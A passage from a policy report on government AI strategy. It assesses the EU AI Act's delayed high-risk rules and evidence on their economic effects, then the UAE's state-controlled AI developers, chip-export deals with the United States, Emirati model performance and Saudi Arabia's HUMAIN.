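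### The digital omnibus

In November 2025 the Commission proposed the "digital omnibus", a package of amendments to several digital laws that it said would save businesses €5 billion by 2029, according to Rijo's *Explaining Digital Omnibus* (2026). The part that changes the AI Act is now law. Parliament approved it by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, on 16 June 2026, according to the European Parliament's press release *AI Act* (2026), and national governments approved it on 29 June.

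The main change is a delay to the rules for high-risk systems. Those for systems in areas such as recruitment will apply from 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026, and those for AI inside regulated products from 2 August 2028. Providers of text, image, audio or video generators that were on the market before August 2026 got four more months, until 2 December 2026, to start marking their output. The amendments also softened a duty to train staff, extended some concessions for small companies to medium-sized ones, and banned AI systems that make sexual images of people without their consent.

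The duties for general-purpose models remained almost unchanged. A less noticed change may help large developers more than start-ups. If a company builds a product on its own model, or on one from another company in its group, the AI Office will usually be its only supervisor under the Act. A start-up that builds on somebody else's model will mostly still answer to national authorities.

The EU had little choice about the delay because the technical standards weren't ready. The European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and published the first standard, on quality management, in October 2026. But the amending law appeared only nine days before the high-risk rules were due to apply. Firms had known since November 2025 that a delay was likely, but cautious firms still had to prepare, and they now have to wait for any benefit. The late change makes the Porter hypothesis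 less likely to hold here, because it depends on firms believing that a rule will last.

Raposo (2026) argues in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* that the changes are "more cosmetic than real" because the demands on high-risk systems remain excessive and the EU has only delayed them. Bertelsmann Stiftung's *Simplifying European AI Regulation* argues that simplification should mean more precise rules and clearer responsibilities, without deregulation. Both are compatible with the view that moving a deadline does little to simplify the rules.

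### Do the rules spread?

The GDPR, the EU's 2018 data protection law, is the standard example of the Brussels effect. Brazil and many other countries have passed similar laws, and many multinational companies apply parts of the GDPR worldwide.

The evidence that the AI Act has influence outside Europe is much weaker. South Korea's AI law, which took effect in January 2026, also puts extra duties on sensitive uses, but the similarity doesn't prove that its drafters copied the EU. The fact that American companies signed the code suggests some de facto effect, since testing a model for release in Europe also benefits its users elsewhere. However, several of these companies already tested their models for dangerous abilities before the Act applied, so the Act doesn't account for all of that testing.

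*Reclaiming Constitutional Authority of Algorithmic Power* (2025) criticises the further claim that European rules deserve to be followed because companies follow them. If a company complies to avoid losing a market, its compliance shows only that the market is valuable.

Developers can respond to a rule by keeping a product out of the market instead of complying, and GovAI's *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK* measures how often this happens. Its researchers examined 375 language model releases by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic between June 2018 and May 2026. They compared EU and UK release dates with those in the United States and used public sources to judge the most likely reason for each difference.

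| | EU | UK |
|---|---|---|
| All releases delayed or withheld | 11% | 7% |
| Meta's releases delayed or withheld | About 26% | About 15% |
| Longest wait for the top-ranked model | 71 days | None |

The 71 days apply only to the web app of Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus in 2024. European software developers could use the model through its programming interface from the first day. The researchers tentatively attribute 56 of the 68 delays and non-releases to regulation, mostly data protection law, and find no strong evidence that the AI Act caused any of them. This finding is only partly reassuring, because the Act's duties for models applied for just ten months of the period and the Commission couldn't yet enforce them.

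The UK and the EU have similar data protection laws, but the EU saw more delays. GovAI suggests that this is because EU regulators enforced the law more aggressively and took longer to clarify how it applies to AI. If so, faster guidance would prevent some delays without changing what the law protects.

Delays have also become rarer. In the first five months of 2026, none of the four companies delayed or withheld a publicly released model in the EU or the UK. The researchers think that American national security concerns may now be the greater barrier to European access, and the US order of June 2026 supports this view. One web app was unavailable for 71 days, which is hardly enough time to build a competing model. European developers therefore had only brief protection from absent rivals, and that protection is shrinking.

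### Do they make European firms more innovative?

Tomić and Dragičević use 4.7 million applications to the European Patent Office to test the common belief that EU regulation stifles innovation. They compare patenting before and after the GDPR, the European Green Deal and the AI Act. Their main comparison is with the United States, but they also build a "synthetic control", a weighted mix of other countries, to estimate how Europe might have developed without the rules.

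European patenting did not fall in absolute terms after any of the three. The EU did better than the United States in AI and green technology. In privacy technology, its patenting fell relative to the comparison countries, but the number of high-quality patents rose. The study also finds that more AI inventors moved from the United States to the EU than in the other direction, which contradicts the usual story of a brain drain.

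These results are good evidence against the claim that European innovation collapsed, but weaker evidence that the AI Act helped. Patent offices normally publish applications 18 months after filing, so the OECD database, released in February 2026, can include few applications filed after mid-2024. The Act's duties for AI models began in mid-2025. The study therefore mostly captures how firms responded to the Act as a proposal, during a worldwide AI boom. Patents also miss much of what matters in language models, since developers keep many of their best techniques secret or publish them instead of patenting them.

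The EU accompanied the AI Act with a €43 billion plan for chips and about €15 billion of research funding for digital technology and industry, and it gave the Green Deal even more support. It passed the GDPR without a comparable package, and privacy is the area where patenting lagged. Tomić and Dragičević conclude that regulation encourages innovation when industrial policy accompanies it, but the subsidies alone could have produced the same pattern.

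Rules can also create a market for inventions that Europeans didn't make. The AI Act requires developers to mark generated content so that machines can recognise it. OpenAI does this with SynthID, a watermark from Google, and Content Credentials, a standard that American companies such as Adobe and Microsoft helped to create. Both predate the requirement, but it gives companies a reason to adopt them. This is close to what the weak Porter hypothesis predicts, and most of the benefit goes to American firms.

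### What happened after the GDPR

The GDPR is a different law, but economists have had years to study its effects.

NBER's *Privacy Regulation and Transatlantic Venture Investment* (2025) summarises a comparison of American and European venture deals from 2014 to 2020. American investors' monthly deals in EU start-ups fell from around 80 to 50, while their deals in American start-ups rose from 200 in 2014 to about 350. This contrast is worrying because Europe already has too little venture capital. However, European investors cut back in both Europe and America, and a privacy law that made European start-ups less attractive would not easily explain the cuts in America. Either the law hurt the investors themselves, or other factors also contributed.

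Janssen, Kesler and colleagues (2022) studied 4.1 million apps in Google's Play Store between 2016 and 2019. They found that the GDPR led about a third of them to leave, and that the number of new apps halved in the following quarters. The drop in new apps matters more than the departures, because many of the apps that left had few users, while nobody can tell in advance which new app will succeed. Janssen and colleagues estimate that in the long run the law reduced both app use and the benefit to consumers by about a third, before counting any gain in privacy.

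Market concentration also rose, at least for a time. Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg (2023) recorded which outside companies supplied more than 27,000 websites with services such as advertising and visitor statistics. In the week after the GDPR took effect, the sites used 15 per cent fewer suppliers for EU visitors. They were more likely to drop small suppliers, so the market became 17 per cent more concentrated, and Google and Facebook gained relative to the rest. The overall effect had disappeared by the end of 2018, but it lasted in advertising, the category regulators watched most closely.

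The GDPR became a model for other countries' laws while American companies kept or increased their lead in European digital markets. This is the best reason to judge the spread of rules separately from the success of local firms.

This applies to some parts of the AI Act more than others. The GDPR covers nearly every organisation that handles personal data, including two-person start-ups. The AI Act's heaviest duties on models apply only to developers who have trained large ones, so they are unlikely to wipe out a third of a market. The postponed rules for high-risk systems are more like the GDPR because they will reach many small companies that have never trained a model.

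### Draghi's criticism and the replies

In a 2024 report on European competitiveness for the Commission, Mario Draghi, a former Italian prime minister and former president of the European Central Bank, counted around 100 EU technology laws and more than 270 regulators active in digital networks. As Tomić and Dragičević summarise his argument, these laws together shift firms' resources from research to paperwork and are one of the main causes of Europe's competitiveness gap.

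Many European companies agree. Vestbee describes a mid-2025 open letter in which more than thirty founders and investors warned that the AI Act risked "creating a fragmented, unpredictable regulatory environment that will undermine innovation". That July, the heads of more than forty large companies, including Mistral, ASML and Airbus, asked the Commission for a two-year pause. Less than a month later, Mistral was on the first list of the code's signatories. The two positions can be consistent, since a company can dislike a law and still want the clearest available way to obey it.

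Some of the lobbying that appears European is partly the work of American companies. CEPA cites a letter from more than 50 companies, including Ericsson, Klarna and Spotify, which asked for regulatory certainty and warned that models without European data "won't understand or reflect European knowledge, culture or languages". Meta drafted the letter after the Irish data protection authority objected to Meta's plans. The point about data is reasonable, and it matters to Mistral as much as to Meta.

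ACT, a trade association for small technology companies, surveyed small technology firms in the EU and the UK. They reported average losses of €94,000 to €322,000 a year from delayed AI models and launches, and six in ten reported delayed access to frontier models. This can be consistent with GovAI's finding that only about a tenth of releases were delayed, because a single delayed model affects everyone who wanted it. Semafor's *Europe’s AI rules slow tech startups while US speeds ahead, report finds* reports that a third of the European developers had removed or weakened features to comply with requirements, while 60 per cent had not.

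The survey has limits. The firms estimated their own losses, and the association campaigns on these issues. The survey also combines EU firms with British ones, which are outside the AI Act unless they sell to the EU, so it can't show what the Act costs. Some of the reported losses come from delayed access to American models. These delays hurt firms that use AI but might help a company that develops competing models. A government that wants both more AI use and a domestic champion has to decide which of these interests to put first.

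Defenders of the rules mostly reply that Draghi blames the wrong cause. Tomić and Dragičević calculate that strict regulation explains only about 2 per cent of the gap in research intensity between the EU and the United States. They attribute the rest to structural causes such as shallower capital markets, a different mix of industries and less public research funding. The calculation covers all industries, so it can't show how much one AI law matters, but it does make regulation an unlikely main cause of the gap. Funcas' *EU Dependence on U.S. Technology* (2026) goes further, arguing that the Act could reduce Europe's dependence on American suppliers if capital markets were also reformed, and that postponing key parts would weaken the EU. Most of that reduction seems to depend on the capital market reform, since better-funded developers would rely less on American technology with or without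 the Act.

For frontier models, the defenders are largely right about why European developers trail. Developers in Canada, South Korea, Japan and India don't have to follow the AI Act at home, and they trail the frontier too. A company that spends a small fraction of what its American rivals do would still be behind if the EU repealed all its digital laws. The critics are more persuasive about smaller companies that use personal data, where evidence from the GDPR supports them. GovAI's findings also point to data protection, so the digital omnibus's proposed changes to the GDPR could matter more to European developers than the delays to the AI Act.

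### Would buyers pay for compliance?

The trust premium is the only one of the three mechanisms that would directly bring a developer money, and it has the least evidence behind it. The Swiss canton of Ticino counted transparency in favour of Apertus, but only after the model had translated about as well as its rivals. Apertus also went well beyond what the AI Act requires, so the example supports doing more than the minimum but doesn't show that compliance alone attracts customers.

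A premium would be more plausible if buyers bore part of the legal risk. A bank that builds a lending tool on a model will have its own duties once the high-risk rules apply, and a well-documented model should make them cheaper to meet. If good documentation saved the bank €200,000 in legal and testing costs, the bank should be willing to pay up to €200,000 more for that model than for an equally good one without it. The EU has postponed the high-risk rules to December 2027, so buyers won't have this reason to pay more until then. Even then, Mistral will need better documentation than Google to charge a premium over it, and Google has far more lawyers.

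Mistral's and Cohere's customers already pay extra for the assurance of independence from American suppliers. They want it because they distrust foreign governments and cloud companies, and they would want it even without the AI Act. When the US government made Anthropic switch off Fable 5 in June 2026, it probably strengthened European developers' sales pitch more than any of the Act's duties on models do.

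## The United Arab Emirates as a case of direct state ownership

South Korea, Canada and the United Kingdom buy, or plan to buy, minority stakes in AI companies. The United Arab Emirates (UAE) has gone much further. Abu Dhabi, its largest and richest emirate, controls all of the country's main AI developers and can spend on a scale few governments could match. If heavy intervention were enough to produce a frontier model, the UAE should have one by now.

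### Who owns the developers

Four organisations do most of the work.

| Organisation | Who controls it | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Technology Innovation Institute (TII) | Abu Dhabi government | Develops the Falcon models |
| Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence (MBZUAI) | State-funded university | Develops the K2 models and works on Jais |
| G42 | State fund Mubadala and other investors | Runs data centres and cloud services, develops the Arabic Jais models |
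| MGX | Mubadala and G42 | Invests in AI companies and data centres |

Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed, the president's brother, is the UAE's national security adviser. He also chairs G42, the country's largest AI company, and MGX, the country's main AI investor.

G42 is hard to classify as state-owned or private, and Joshi calls it both in different passages. According to the consulting firm Deloitte, Mubadala, one of Abu Dhabi's sovereign wealth funds, owns part of it. In 2024, Microsoft agreed to invest $1.5 billion in the company. The state clearly directs G42, whatever the size of its stake.

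The UAE government has three model developers of its own, but it also wants American models and hasn't closed its market to foreign AI. Abu Dhabi's government uses a cloud service from the American company Oracle, which runs partly on G42's infrastructure. CNAS puts the service's budget at $3.54 billion and its size at just over 4,000 GPUs. That is nearly $900,000 per GPU, so the budget presumably covers much more than computing. *OpenAI expands Abu Dhabi partnerships across energy, government, investment* (Lee, 2026) reports that OpenAI signed agreements in Abu Dhabi in November 2026 covering energy, investment and public services.

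### Where the $148 billion went

The UAE's AI minister, Omar Al Olama, said in November 2025 that the country had invested $148 billion in AI since the start of 2024. Semafor's *UAE touts $148B investment in AI* (2025) lists two components of that total.

| | Dirhams | US dollars |
|---|---|---|
| Investments abroad | 180 billion | 49 billion |
| Stargate UAE data centre | 100 billion | 27 billion |
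| Everything else | 263 billion | 72 billion |
| Total | 543 billion | 148 billion |

Some of the $148 billion is probably not Emirati, and some of it may be only a promise. MEA Tech Watch's *UAE Accelerates Strategic AI Transformation in 2025 with Global Infrastructure Leadership* describes the whole sum as domestic, which contradicts Semafor, but also counts commitments by foreign companies such as Microsoft. Microsoft (2025) plans to spend $15.2 billion in the UAE between 2023 and 2029, and stresses that it isn't raising this money there. Neither Semafor nor MEA Tech Watch gives a figure for models.

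Much of the foreign investment goes through MGX, which has bought shares in competing American developers. It gained $20 billion on Anthropic alone when that company listed on Nasdaq, according to Varghese's *From data centres to $20b Anthropic gain* (2026). This is nearly six times the public money in South Korea's frontier project. MGX has also raised $49 billion through an AI fund, according to Zawya's *Abu Dhabi’s MGX scoops up $49bln via AI-focused fund*, and wants more than $100 billion in assets. This has worked very well as an investment policy and gives the UAE a share of the frontier developers' profits, but it does not give the country a model of its own.

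### The campus

In May 2025 the American and Emirati presidents unveiled plans for a five-gigawatt AI campus in Abu Dhabi. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025) calls it the largest such deployment outside the United States. *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet* (Zanon, 2026) reports that the campus, at full capacity, could use power equal to a quarter of the UAE's current demand.

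The first gigawatt is Stargate UAE, a project of G42, OpenAI, Oracle, NVIDIA, SoftBank and Cisco. The AI minister's latest estimate of its cost is more than $30 billion (Cabral, 2026, *Stargate UAE data centre to cost more than $30bn, AI minister says*). By December 2026, Khazna, a G42 company, had finished two buildings for the first 200 megawatts and was starting to commission them, according to Telecompaper's *G42 reaches key construction milestones at UAE-US AI campus*. The UAE's embassy in Washington had promised 500 megawatts in 2026.

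These buildings matter more for frontier training than anything the other governments have paid for. A 100-megawatt site holds about 35,000 NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs (the B200 generation). If each does twice the work of an H100, a frontier training run of late 2026 would take almost three years on the first 200 megawatts and about seven months on a full gigawatt. The same run would take four years at a European gigafactory with 100,000 H100s. However, the UAE is building Stargate mainly for OpenAI and other American companies, so any frontier model trained there is likely to be American.

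The war with Iran has made a single giant campus look unwise. Iranian missiles and drones damaged two Amazon data centres in the UAE in March 2026, and a month later Iran's armed forces named Stargate as a target in a published video. *The UAE is splitting up its $30bn AI data centre* (Stan, 2026) cites a Reuters report that planners are replacing the campus with smaller sites across the country, some of them underground and with air defences. Reuters could not establish whether anyone had approved the new plan or what it would cost.

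### American permission

The UAE first tried to work with both American and Chinese technology companies. That ended in 2023, when the US government restricted chip exports to the country because of its ties to China. Accounts differ on whether the UAE then broke with China completely. DW's *How the Iran war has disrupted Abu Dhabi's AI strategy* (2026) cites a report that it cut all AI ties with China, while Joshi writes that it kept several important partnerships.

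G42 has since accepted unusually close supervision. Its 2024 deal with Microsoft came with binding rules on cybersecurity, export controls and data protection, which both companies worked out with their governments. According to the UAE Embassy's *The UAE-US AI & Advanced Tech Partnership*, G42 is also testing a system that tracks every workload on its American chips so that US officials can check who is using them.

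The chips still arrived slowly. Just Security's *The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline* (2026) reports that G42 had hoped for 100,000 a year. In November 2025 the Commerce Department approved 35,000 Blackwell chips, after pressing the UAE to make its promised investments in America. Only a first batch had arrived by July 2026.

That month the United States changed its rules to let the Emirati government, G42, its cloud subsidiary Core42 and eight American companies import advanced AI chips without a licence (Federal Register, *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates*, 2026). Other companies in the UAE, including state-owned ones, still need a licence.

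The approval for G42 and Core42 expires on 6 April 2027. If they haven't become US companies by then, they must apply again. Emirati officials have reportedly promised that American investors will own most of G42. The UAE may therefore have to give up majority ownership of its national champion to keep it supplied with chips.

The permission may not last either. Just Security notes that Sheikh Tahnoon bought a half-billion-dollar stake in a cryptocurrency venture of the Trump and Witkoff families before the 2025 approvals, and argues that a change of leadership in Washington could put the arrangement at risk. *The Commodification of AI Sovereignty* (Yew, Creasey et al., 2026) compares today's deals between governments and AI suppliers to the concessions that gave foreign oil companies control over land in the Middle East, but acknowledges that the comparison is imperfect. One difference is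 particularly bad for the UAE, because oil states could keep pumping after they nationalised their wells, while a state that seized a data centre would get no chips beyond those already inside it.

### The models

The table lists the main Emirati models from 2023 to 2025. All of them are open-weight.

| Model | Released | Developer | Parameters | Starting point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon 180B | September 2023 | TII | 180 billion | From scratch |
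| Falcon-H1 | May 2025 | TII | Up to 34 billion | From scratch |
| K2 Think | September 2025 | MBZUAI and G42 | 32 billion | Alibaba's Qwen2.5 |
| Jais 2 | December 2025 | G42, MBZUAI and Cerebras | Up to 70 billion | From scratch |
| K2-V2 | December 2025 | MBZUAI | 70 billion | From scratch |

At its release, Falcon 180B was one of the largest open-weight models in the world, and it outscored Meta's Llama 2 on the main public leaderboard for open models. The UAE's later models are smaller, while other countries' models have grown. Mistral Large 3, South Korea's A.X K1 and China's Kimi K3 all have more than 500 billion parameters.

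Independent assessments of the later models are unflattering. Researchers who spoke anonymously to DW found the results from Jais "surprisingly poor", though DW doesn't specify which version they used. Others said the developers of K2 Think had overstated its performance. A team at ETH Zurich, which helped build Apertus, found that some of the questions used to test K2 Think were also in its training data. In January 2026, MBZUAI released K2 Think V2, which is built on its own K2-V2 instead of the earlier Chinese base model.

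Motif 3, a model from a South Korean start-up, scored 47 points on the Intelligence Index. If the South Korean science ministry ranked it correctly in August 2026, every Emirati and French model scored lower, although the UAE had spent far more on AI than South Korea or France.

### Did results rise with spending?

The training runs suggest that they didn't. TII trained Falcon 180B on 3.5 trillion tokens, and MBZUAI trained K2-V2 on about 12 trillion. The table estimates training compute at six operations per parameter per token, as for the Korean and Indian models, and compares each model with an American one released about half a year earlier.

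| | 2023 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Emirati model | Falcon 180B: 3.8 × 10²⁴ | K2-V2: 5 × 10²⁴ |
| American model | GPT-4: about 2 × 10²⁵ | Grok 4: about 5 × 10²⁶ |
| Emirati share | About a fifth | 1% |

The UAE came closest to the frontier before it spent most of the $148 billion. Training K2-V2 took only about a third more computing than training Falcon 180B, and less than training Switzerland's Apertus. At the price of Sarvam's GPUs, K2-V2's main training run would have cost about $6 million, not counting experiments or staff.

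This shows that the state mostly paid for other things, not that state-owned developers are bad at building models. Chip restrictions explain only part of that choice, because TII had trained Falcon 180B on GPUs rented from Amazon, and the government could have rented more. It seems to have decided that shares in American developers and data centers full of American chips were a better use of the money, and given MGX's profit on its Anthropic investment, it may have been right.

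### Saudi Arabia's HUMAIN

Saudi Arabia founded a similar company, HUMAIN, in May 2025 under its sovereign wealth fund. HUMAIN aims to have 1.9 gigawatts of computing capacity by 2030, according to the Middle East Institute, a Washington think tank. It has also invested $3 billion in xAI, according to Fortune (2026). HUMAIN's Arabic chatbot runs on ALLaM, a model with 34 billion parameters.

The company has so far achieved much less than it planned. It advertised 600,000 NVIDIA chips over three years, but received American approval for 35,000 in November 2025. Just Security reports that its executives gave few details of their plans on a popular Saudi podcast in May 2026, and that some listeners mocked them online. Saudi officials had already begun to talk more about using AI than about training new models. The July 2026 rule gave Saudi Arabia nothing, although the country will probably ask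 for the same treatment.

### What state control makes easier

Speed is the clearest advantage. The UAE finished its first campus buildings 19 months after announcing the project, while Europe's first gigafactories will probably take more than three years. A government that controls the land, the power supply, the builder and the investor doesn't have to wait for a consortium to form.

The UAE's lead over the United States is much smaller. In a model cited by Just Security, the average time to connect a 100-megawatt data centre was 22 months in the UAE before the war, compared with 24 in the United States. With a six-month delay, 10 per cent higher construction costs and war insurance, returns in the UAE probably fall below those in the United States.

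The UAE's cheap energy and patient capital should last longer. Mohammed Soliman of the Middle East Institute told DW that the war had changed the political risk but not these fundamentals. Semafor's *Abu Dhabi’s bet on AI is starting to pay off* seems right to argue that the emirate has succeeded in attracting and making investments, and now has to compete in innovation.

The most interesting argument is that the UAE's investments in American firms, and the American supercomputers it hosts, give it bargaining power. Joshi writes that the UAE uses them as a kind of geopolitical insurance. Britain hopes to gain similar bargaining power by making chips, but the UAE already has some. Its investment promises helped it get the 2025 licence, and few countries of its size could have obtained the July 2026 rule.

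But this insurance didn't cover the June 2026 cut-off. Gulf investors already owned shares in Anthropic, yet Fable 5 became unavailable in Abu Dhabi, as it did everywhere else. The July rule is about chips, so it doesn't guarantee access to anyone's models. The UAE, like other countries, could fall back on a Chinese open-weight model such as Kimi K3. In British and American government tests that Woodward and Rogoyski describe, Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps in a simulated attack on a company network, against 28.5 for the leading American models. A model with that ability would be useful for testing defences. But Washington supplied chips on the understanding that the UAE would keep its distance from China, so running a Chinese model on them could be awkward. This is a decent reason for the UAE to go on training its own models, even mediocre ones.

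### What state control makes harder

TII and MBZUAI compete to some extent, but both depend on the same government, and MBZUAI works with G42 on Jais and K2 Think. Outside investors cannot easily back a rival because the state has most of the capital, computing power and customers. South Korea had room for a late entrant like Motif, but the UAE has no obvious source of a similar entrant.

The UAE's reliance on AI workers trained abroad is a related weakness. Just Security cites an estimate that only about 15 per cent of the UAE's AI workers studied in the country, compared with more than half in Saudi Arabia and over 90 per cent in Israel. A war gives expatriate engineers a reason to leave, and they can take their know-how with them. MBZUAI opened its graduate programmes to reduce this reliance, but doing so will take many years.

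Finally, hardly any other country could afford the UAE's approach. Al Olama's figure of $148 billion comes to about $13,000 for each of the UAE's roughly 11 million residents. Britain's Sovereign AI Fund has £640 million, including £140 million added in the October Budget, or about £9 per person. Even if half of the Emirati figure turned out to be foreign money or unfulfilled promises, Britain would have to spend well over $400 billion to match the other half per person.
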